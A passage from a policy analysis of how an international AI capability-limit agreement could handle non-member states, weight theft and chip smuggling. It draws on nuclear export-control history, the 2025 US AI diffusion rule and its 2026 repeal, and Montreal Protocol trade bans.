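These statements show that fear of rivals is common, but a rival can overtake a country without stealing anything. In the model, G is the gain from joining if theft were impossible, so it includes the harm from an outsider that advances through its own work. If a government expects China to win the race unaided, its G may be negative, in which case it would refuse to join even if its laboratories were secure. Fear of theft is the deciding reason only for a government that would join if its models could not be stolen.

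None of the officials and executives quoted above draws this distinction, so their statements cannot show how much fear of theft contributes. Governments' actions do not show it either, because no government has had to accept or reject such an agreement.

Some statements mention theft or copying, but not as a reason for refusing to join a treaty. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. Amodei uses the remark to support a wider worry that authoritarian states will build the most powerful AI. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, which it made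 while arguing for tighter export controls.

The clearest link between theft and the willingness to slow down comes from a rule in Amodei's September essay. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes it, democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. Epoch AI estimates that this lead has averaged seven months. If Chinese spies copied the best unreleased American model, most of the lead could disappear in a day, along with most of the slowdown the rule allows. The rule is about democracies slowing down without China, though. If China were a member of the agreement and inspectors could verify that it had stopped, the size of the lead would matter much less.

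Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep pace with China, but finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." Military dominance also depends on factories, energy, engineers and alliances, so a small advantage in models isn't enough to secure it. The same reasoning applies to theft. A government that treats any loss of its lead as a disaster will set D_in very high and refuse to join at even a small risk of theft, while one that thinks a stolen model gives an outsider only a modest advantage can accept much more risk.

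Fear of theft is probably a minor concern for China. Its companies already publish the weights of many of their best models, and it has less of a lead to protect. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

### Whether an agreement can work with some states outside

The MIRI team replies that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker." It argues that if members control the supply of advanced chips, outsiders will struggle to train better models, and their existing chips will gradually wear out or become obsolete. The United States, China and other large economies would pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, making it cheaper for smaller countries to join later. Members would reward countries for joining, penalize those that stayed out, and disrupt dangerous projects if nothing else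 worked. The team expects that building superintelligence outside the coalition would then be "a visible, difficult, losing bet."

Its historical examples support only part of this. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty, and other states have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear program. Pressure can make a forbidden program slower and more expensive, but it does not reliably stop a determined government.

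The reply is strongest for a middle power that imports its chips. It works only partly for a small state, which could still use a stolen model even if it lacked the chips to build a better one.

The reply fails against a rival great power that refuses to join, and the MIRI team comes close to saying so. It believes outsiders could hardly produce state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and their close allies were all members. But it also acknowledges that if a state with its own chips raced for superintelligence, other states that were not sure they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race.

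McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that other countries would use American limits to catch up or race ahead. They write that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They also argue that verification would require detailed access to models, data and code, which competing countries are unlikely to grant. This last objection is strong against a limit that depends on testing models, but weaker against a limit on training compute, which inspectors can check without reading the weights.

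McBride and Thierer also doubt that AI creates the extreme dangers a treaty would address, so they see the gain from joining as small or negative even without theft. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone can accept their claims about rivals and still want an agreement that includes China. The MIRI team and the sceptics agree that an American halt would not last long if China kept going, but they disagree about whether China would join and comply.

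Most opinion on a deal with China is pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department specialist in arms control with Russia, rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. Goldstein and Salib, however, think a mutual deal is possible if Washington is prepared to threaten throttling.

The design of the limit could also affect whether states join. A ban on large training runs would leave China with weaker models than America's, which is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. A ceiling on tested ability, set at the level of the best American model, would let China catch up. That might persuade China to join, but American politicians who want to stay ahead of China would find it harder to accept.

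How many states must join also depends on how long the halt has to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the number of states needed among its open research questions. Six months later, Scher and colleagues answered that a halt must extend to all countries. They have in mind a halt of possibly decades, while one by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years. A two-year pause to work on safety might therefore succeed with many states outside, as long as none of them stole a frontier model and built on it.

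## Export controls agreed among supplier states

The MIRI team would deal with states outside the agreement mainly by controlling the supply of chips, which one country can rarely do alone. If the United States refuses to sell a machine and the Netherlands sells a similar one, an American company loses a customer with little effect on the buyer. In a supplier regime, the states that make a critical technology agree on common export rules to prevent this.

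### How a supplier regime works

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments control exports of nuclear material and equipment. The group describes its rules in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members keep two lists. The first covers equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. A state without nuclear weapons can buy these only if it accepts IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all its nuclear activities. The second covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

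Suppose a company in a member state wants to export high-frequency inverters, which control electric motors both in factories and in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It applies to its own government for a license. Officials ask how and where the buyer will use the goods, and check whether another member has refused a similar sale. If one has, they must consult that member before approving this one. Even if the goods are on neither list, a catch-all rule adopted in 2004 lets governments stop the sale when they suspect a weapons program.

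Each government makes its own licensing decisions. The guidelines are not legally binding, the group has no secretariat, and any change requires consensus. Checks after delivery are particularly weak. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, points out that exporters have few ways to ensure a buyer does not misuse dual-use goods.

Supplier export controls can constrain states that have signed no agreement, because the rules apply to sellers. An outsider that wants to buy a centrifuge needs a license from a supplier government, and those governments have agreed to refuse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, the group treated India and Pakistan, which had both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as principal targets from the start.

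This power over outsiders causes resentment. In the 1970s French officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and developing countries have called the group discriminatory. Chip suppliers would face the same complaint if they denied hardware to half the world.

### India's test and the first controls

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The sale predated the IAEA and came without safeguards. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

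Kissinger then brought together the main suppliers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), France was especially important because it was a major exporter outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus.

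That promise also limited what the group could do. France would not require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, so the 1970s guidelines covered only what members exported. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that members also put off dealing with dual-use goods and sharing intelligence about suspicious purchases. The full group met in September 1977, published its guidelines in 1978, and did not meet again until 1991.

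### A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs

Pakistan began its enrichment program in those years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had joined a Dutch engineering company in May 1972. The company worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that within a week Khan was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo without clearance, with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he had unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs for 16 days while translating them. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.

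Accounts differ on how early anyone could have caught Khan. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he was hired, because he asked about matters unrelated to his work. *Part 1* (2021), an online history of the affair, finds no reason to think he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep watching him.

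In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that made centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had enough enriched uranium for a weapon.

The supplier list may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts itself. Most of what it bought was dual-use and uncontrolled. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters for centrifuges. It approached other manufacturing countries one by one, because there was no suppliers' meeting at which to raise this and it was wary of involving the Soviet Union. In October 1978, six months after Pakistan had first enriched uranium, British officials were still deciding whether to control inverters.

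### What nuclear controls delayed and what they missed

The suppliers did close one route to a bomb, the purchase of a complete plant to make the nuclear material. Under American pressure, France canceled the sale of a plant that would have let Pakistan extract plutonium from spent fuel. Blackford wrote in 2005 that the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. He argues that without the controls, Iran and Libya might have bought what they needed from established companies.

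Iran and Libya turned to Khan instead. In the 1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed and selling the surplus. Iran received centrifuge components, while Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered parts for another 10,000. Libya also got blueprints for a nuclear weapon, reportedly of Chinese origin, and is said to have paid Khan over $100 million in all. He is suspected of supplying North Korea too.

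By then the network no longer depended on European factories. A Malaysian company made thousands of aluminum parts, apparently believing they were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. In October 2003 a ship carrying components for 1,000 centrifuges was stopped on its way to Libya, and Libya gave up its program two months later. Blackford concludes that emerging suppliers outside the regime can make advanced nuclear equipment once they have the designs, which remained in circulation.

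After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered in 1991, the Nuclear Suppliers Group finally agreed on a dual-use list, regular exchange of information and full safeguards as a condition of sale (it exempted India from the safeguards condition in 2008). Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated controls on Pakistan's purchases much sooner if it had kept meeting. But France would still have had to agree, and Pakistan moved quickly.

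Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that even good controls could have done much, arguing that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help. An early American study, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, reached a similar conclusion, except that a less developed country would need outside help to do it quickly. On this view, supplier controls delay a state's progress, and theft shortens the delay.

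Someone who steals model weights has an easier task than Khan did. Khan had blueprints but still had to build thousands of centrifuges, whereas stolen weights are ready to run on chips the thief may already own. Training a successor model is closer to Khan's problem, because it requires a large stock of equipment that few companies can make.

### The chip supply chain

Advanced chips are much harder to make than basic centrifuges, and fewer companies make them. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each item on the nuclear dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company. Scher and colleagues described the main steps in late 2025:

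| Step | What it provides | Main suppliers, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The layout of the chip | Nvidia (United States), for the vast majority of AI chips |
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | The processor itself | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 percent of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast access to data | Two or three companies, mostly South Korean |

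Probably only two or three factories could run the process used to make most AI chips. Belfield estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so suppliers could restrict only those without cutting anyone off from phones or laptops.

China is the main exception to this concentration because it makes some of its own AI chips. If it stayed outside the regime, it could supply itself and sell to other states outside it. It might export few chips while its own companies were short of them, but a small state would not need many.

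Governments can require export licenses for AI models too, as the US government did in June for Anthropic's latest ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company shut them off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A license requirement can stop lawful access, but it does not stop spies from stealing the weights. Once a state has stolen them, chips are the main thing suppliers can still withhold.

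### Article VI and the Secure Chips Agreement

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require every sale of AI chips, or of the equipment to make them, to be authorized and tracked by the agreement's technical body. Members could normally buy chips. Applications from non-members to buy either chips or equipment would face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them without a strong reason to approve. Non-members would also need authorization to buy other advanced chips.

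Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap annual production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. The rules are strictest for chipmaking equipment because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer.

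The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves each decision to the exporting government, so one lenient member can undermine the others. Article VI largely removes that discretion. It is also more ambitious, because the United States and China must first agree on a treaty.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement could start with fewer states. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country that an international AI agency had not certified as regulating frontier AI safely. An excluded country could regain access by complying. Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already cooperate on chip controls. It would develop in four phases:

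1. Chipmakers and large buyers record who owns each advanced chip. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry.
2. Every company that handles a chip becomes responsible for it, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could reveal its rough location by how long it takes to answer a signal, or slow down unless it regularly receives a new authorization.
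4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not comply with the AI agency's safeguards.

The built-in controls would help most against theft, because members could disable smuggled chips remotely. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust versions are two to five years away, and it assumes an opponent who would face serious consequences if caught tampering. A state outside the agreement that has already lost its chip supply has less to fear from being caught. Chips sold before the controls exist would also lack them.

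Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and foreign chip industries. He also expects resentment from large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia unless they find the rules acceptable. In 2024 he wrote that most assessments considered smuggling small and insignificant, but prosecutors have since described some large smuggling operations.

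### Smuggling in 2025 and 2026

Four US criminal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 involve about $974 million of restricted Nvidia chips and servers, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). Eleven people face charges, and two have pleaded guilty. In each case a front company bought the hardware legally in the United States, the paperwork named a false final buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the goods on to China.

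On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). At 2025 prices, $300 million would buy roughly 10,000 H100s, equal to the middle power's entire stock in the earlier examples.

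Some chips reach questionable users without an obvious crime. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. It also reports that the United States now requires licenses for most advanced-chip shipments to five more countries.

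Allies also appear to help enforce the rules. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and employees of the server maker Super Micro, with illegally selling 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The case suggests that Taiwan is willing to prosecute people in its most important industry, but also that the controls can fail inside the companies that are supposed to apply them.

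In November, 15 security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting chips. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment. The letter does not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong, but it identifies a real conflict of interest, because a chipmaker loses revenue whenever it turns away a suspicious customer.

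Nobody knows how much smuggling gets through, because prosecutions cover only the cases investigators have found. Many of these allegations have yet to be tested in court.

### How well chip controls would work against each outsider

Chip controls would do little to stop a small state that only wants to run a stolen model. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 2 terabytes of memory. One B300 server has about that much, so two would run the model comfortably. The Taiwanese case alone involved 130 of these servers. At the usual eight chips each, they would have more computing power than the small state's 1,000 H100s.

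Controls could still limit how many copies of a stolen model a small state runs and keep it from training a large successor. To get from 1,000 chips to 10,000, the state would have to smuggle in hundreds of servers and find the power and engineers to run them. A purchase of that size would be easier to notice than one that fits in a few crates.

The middle power is the best target for controls because it needs a large, regular supply of imported chips. Smuggling could replace some of that supply, and so could renting. Article VI would let outsiders rent chips in members' monitored data centers, where they could not train a model above the limit. But an outsider could move its everyday computing there and save its own chips for training. It might also run the stolen model on rented chips, since monitors who check only the type of computation would see a model answering questions and might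 not know whose model it was. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban such rentals if necessary.

The middle power would also keep the chips it already had. The MIRI team expects these to wear out, but better algorithms could make up for the losses. If 15 percent of the chips failed each year and none could be replaced, 44 percent would be left after five years. The table shows what the remaining chips could do, compared with the full stock today, at different rates of algorithmic progress.

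| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective training capacity after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 times today's |
| 1.1-fold | 0.7 times |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach's low estimate) | 4.7 times |
| 3-fold (2025 draft) | 108 times |

Even at Gundlach's low estimate, the state gains far more from algorithms than it loses in hardware. But that estimate comes from a period of open research and rapidly growing computing power. The results for a state working alone with a shrinking stock of chips could be closer to those in the first two rows, especially if members also stopped publishing their research. The effectiveness of chip controls therefore depends heavily on how well members keep new training methods secret.

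Refusing to sell finished chips to a rival great power matters less than refusing to sell it the equipment to make them. China already makes chips, and the $974 million in the American cases is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Controls can still slow China down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that developers have adapted with more efficient algorithms and DeepSeek still built highly competitive models. Denying China ASML's machines would keep its factories behind for longer, until it learned to make its own machines.

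If the great power outside the agreement were the United States, the remaining suppliers would have much less leverage. They could withhold Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, but the United States designs most of the world's AI chips and protects several of these suppliers militarily.

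## The 2025 US AI diffusion rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. It also included the first US export control on model weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. Its design is still directly relevant to an agreement on capability limits, because it tied the number of chips a country could buy to how well the buyers guarded them.

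The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, set out the rule in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. BIS considered this kind of diversion an even greater danger for model weights because they are so easy to copy. The United States could impose the rule alone, rather than negotiating it in a supplier regime, because its export controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

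### The three groups of countries

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close partners | No license, if the buyer promised not to pass the chips on | No license, if the buyer stored them under set security conditions |
| Most other countries | License normally granted until the country reached its allocation | License normally refused |
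| Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia | License normally refused | License normally refused |

The rule classified companies by headquarters as well as location, so BIS would have treated the German subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. The first group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the middle group with India, Israel and Switzerland.

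BIS measured the allocations in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import chips totaling up to 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, which matches the estimate in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips.

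Every country in the middle group had the same allocation, so India would have had no more than Malta. For a small state the limit was very generous, at fifty times the 1,000 chips in the earlier examples.

BIS wanted the allocation to be enough to train any model short of the frontier, and it expected frontier training runs to keep growing severalfold each year. At the rate used earlier, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, so a country that pooled its whole allocation might have come closer to the frontier than BIS intended.

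Buyers outside the third group needed no license for small orders. Each could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, after certifying that it was within the limit. These chips did not count toward the country's allocation. BIS had designed the rule to keep countries from training frontier models. It would have done almost nothing to stop a small state in the middle group from running a large stolen model, since 32 H100s are enough to do so.

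### Approved data-center operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user." Companies from the middle group could apply country by country. Each approved company could have about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027. These chips did not count against the country's allocation. BIS set the figures to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

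Companies from the first group could get a single approval for data centers anywhere outside the third group. They could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the first group, and at most 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 250,000 in the second group, but no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

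In return, operators had to accept security conditions that BIS could check. Applicants had to disclose their business with governments and militaries in the third group. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, also restricted where operators could store the weights of controlled models. Operators could fine-tune such a model with up to 25 percent of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, the limit is 5×10^25 operations, which is 500 times what the MIRI draft would let members add to an existing model.

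### Classification 4E091

BIS gave model weights their own entry, 4E091, on the US list of controlled goods. The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. BIS chose training compute as the measure because it generally rises with performance, and said it would consider better measures.

The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Published weights let small research groups study the models' safety, for example, and small companies build products on them. Developers could also train an open model further without making it subject to the controls, as long as the added training used no more than 2×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations in the original training, whichever was higher.

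A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a model when a better one was free to download. If open models trail closed ones by four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a new closed model would have become exempt after roughly that long. It would have stayed controlled for much longer under a capability limit that also stopped members from publishing new models.

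The threshold was a bigger problem. BIS had expected the next generation of models to exceed it, but developers found ways to make much more capable models that stayed below it. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have been outside 4E091 from the day Anthropic finished them.

The control also reached models trained abroad. BIS applied the reasoning behind its controls on foreign-made chips to data centers, treating a data center as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product. If a Brazilian laboratory had trained a model with 2×10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in São Paulo, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to Argentina. Further training on other chips would not have removed the requirement. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be suspicious when the US subsidiary of a company from outside the first group wanted to train such a model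 on their machines.

### Lawful transfers and theft

A license requirement gives a government a say in where companies keep their models. BIS could have refused to let an American company store weights in a poorly guarded data center abroad, or required the company to improve security there first. Limiting the number of copies and where they were kept would have left spies fewer targets. BIS wrote that exporting advanced models to any destination, even an ally, increases the risk of theft.

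A license requirement does not stop theft, and most of the best models are on servers in the United States, where an export rule places no security requirements on them. A company could have complied fully with the rule while keeping its model weights on researchers' laptops in California.

The rule did little about insiders either. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export. BIS waived the license requirement for permanent employees of companies from the first group, so laboratories could keep their foreign engineers working on the weights without seeking licenses for many of their staff. But the waiver also left the rule with no protection against an employee recruited by a foreign government.

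The rule did not cover distillation. BIS placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet, because it wanted people everywhere to benefit from them without holding the weights.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the diffusion rule, with compliance due on May 15 |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will repeal the rule and will not enforce it |
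| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of certain advanced chips to China case by case |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS says that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licenses |
| July 2026 | BIS gives the United Arab Emirates better treatment |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS repeals the diffusion rule and restricts remote access to chips |

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the later rule, describes protests at the time from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. In the meantime, the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered.

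Since 2023, BIS had required licenses for chips sold to Chinese companies outside China. The diffusion rule rewrote that provision, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear how much of the requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for such sales and that nobody knows how many chips were sold this way. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS said in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement remained fully in force. BIS did not tell data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

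The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule," which BIS says it never enforced. Morrison Foerster confirms the removal of classification 4E091. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the other deletions, including the country allocations, the data-center approvals, the rule's extension to models trained abroad and the legal definition of "model weights."

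Washington can still restrict particular models. It did so in June 2026 with Anthropic's latest ones, even though it was not enforcing 4E091 at the time. But it no longer has a standing license requirement for the weights of advanced models as a class. BIS kept its authority over chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination, so a later administration could reintroduce chip allocations without rebuilding that part of the law.

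### The November 2026 rule

The new rule deals mainly with rented computing power. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could therefore lawfully use them in a Malaysian data center. Exporters now need a license for chips they know will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or the other arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centers count as one, and the rule exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies.

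Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. A company that rented that many would need about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to prevent large training runs but much too high to keep anyone from running a stolen model. Under the earlier assumptions, 760 H100s could run about 7,600 copies at once, and a company could rent another 760 from an unconnected data center.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with further license requirements, a lower standing in the export control system and restrictions on their exports to the United States.

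Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years and the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. Morrison Foerster is more critical of how BIS treats past rentals to Chinese companies, and calls the rule's claims about whether they were legal contestable. Data centers that already provide such rentals have 90 days to get a license or risk losing future chip supplies.

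BIS (2026) said when it announced the rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Tiered access and its costs

The diffusion rule tied large chip allocations to good security. An approved company in a middle-group country could have had 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than six times the allocation for all unapproved buyers in that country. That was a strong incentive to guard a data center well, and an agreement on capability limits could use the same one. But BIS dropped the rule before companies had to decide whether to accept the conditions, so it is unknown whether they would have.

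Supporters of the rule could also argue that it allowed more time to prepare for new models. BIS wanted each generation to spread in stages, so that people could study the risks and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters reached more countries. A worldwide license requirement would also have shown the government where the chips were going, which would have helped investigators find smugglers.

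Those stages meant that countries in the middle group would stay a generation behind. Their governments could have doubled their national allocations by promising to protect chips, but this would not have moved them into the first group. Poland could have matched Germany's security and still faced a limit that Germany did not, so it is unsurprising that partners and allies protested. The full safeguards rule that nuclear suppliers adopted in the 1990s instead lets any non-nuclear state meet the same condition by accepting inspections. A chip agreement would probably cause less resentment if it published its standards and gave first-group treatment to every state that met them.

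Gayed opposes the diffusion rule on free-market grounds, calling it central planning and saying it drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. He offers no evidence that it did, and his article recommends Nvidia's shares, but the incentive he describes is real. A country that wanted 80,000 chips and could import only 50,000 from American suppliers would have had good reason to seek the other 30,000 from China. If those chips had been outside US jurisdiction, any model trained on them would have been too, so the country would have avoided both the chip allocation and the weights control. Its money would also have helped China build more factories.

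China had few chips to spare, which limited this risk in the short term. The US was also trying to make Chinese chips less attractive. On the day BIS dropped the diffusion rule, it issued guidance on how one of its general prohibitions applies to those chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). But a capability limit might have to last a decade or more, and over that time a cap that pushes dozens of countries toward another supplier could do more harm than good.

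The November rule also has tiers, but they depend more on who owns a company. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Gayed approves of this because it gives American businesses an advantage. The exemption also makes some sense for security, since the US government can supervise American companies more easily. But a Malaysian company can't qualify for the exemption by improving its security, so the exemption gives it no incentive to improve.

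US policy also changed faster than a foreign government could adapt to it. A country that started drafting security laws in January 2025 to earn a larger allocation would have found in May that the larger allocation was no longer available. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some powerful chips for China, in the class of Nvidia's H200, from normal refusal to case-by-case review. Six months later, BIS (2026) rewarded the United Arab Emirates for its commitment to effective export controls and its close military and commercial ties with the United States, but kept the license requirement for chips, with exceptions. The Emirates had been in the middle group under the 2025 rule and improved their position through a bilateral relationship, not by meeting a standard open to every country.

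A treaty would be harder to reverse than a regulation that one agency can suspend with an announcement. This would make both its rewards for good security and its ban on supplying outsiders more credible. When controls depend on a single government, an outsider can reasonably hope that the next administration, or the same one a year later, will reverse them.

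## Trade bans on states that stay outside a treaty

Export controls limit what members sell to outsiders, but members can also refuse to buy from them. Two treaties with almost universal membership restrict both sales and purchases. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has outlawed chemical weapons since 1997.

### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

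The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and cleaning solvents, destroy it. If only some countries had stopped making CFCs, factories elsewhere could have taken over their customers. Article 4 therefore bans trade in the chemicals between parties, the states that have joined, and non-parties. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), adds bans as the protocol covers more chemicals:

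| Chemicals | Import ban starts | Export ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons covered since 1987 | 1990 | 1993 |
| More CFCs and two solvents, added in 1990 | Within a year of the amendment taking effect | A year after it takes effect |
| HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs | 2004 | 2004 |
| HFCs, which replaced many HCFCs | 2033 | 2033 |

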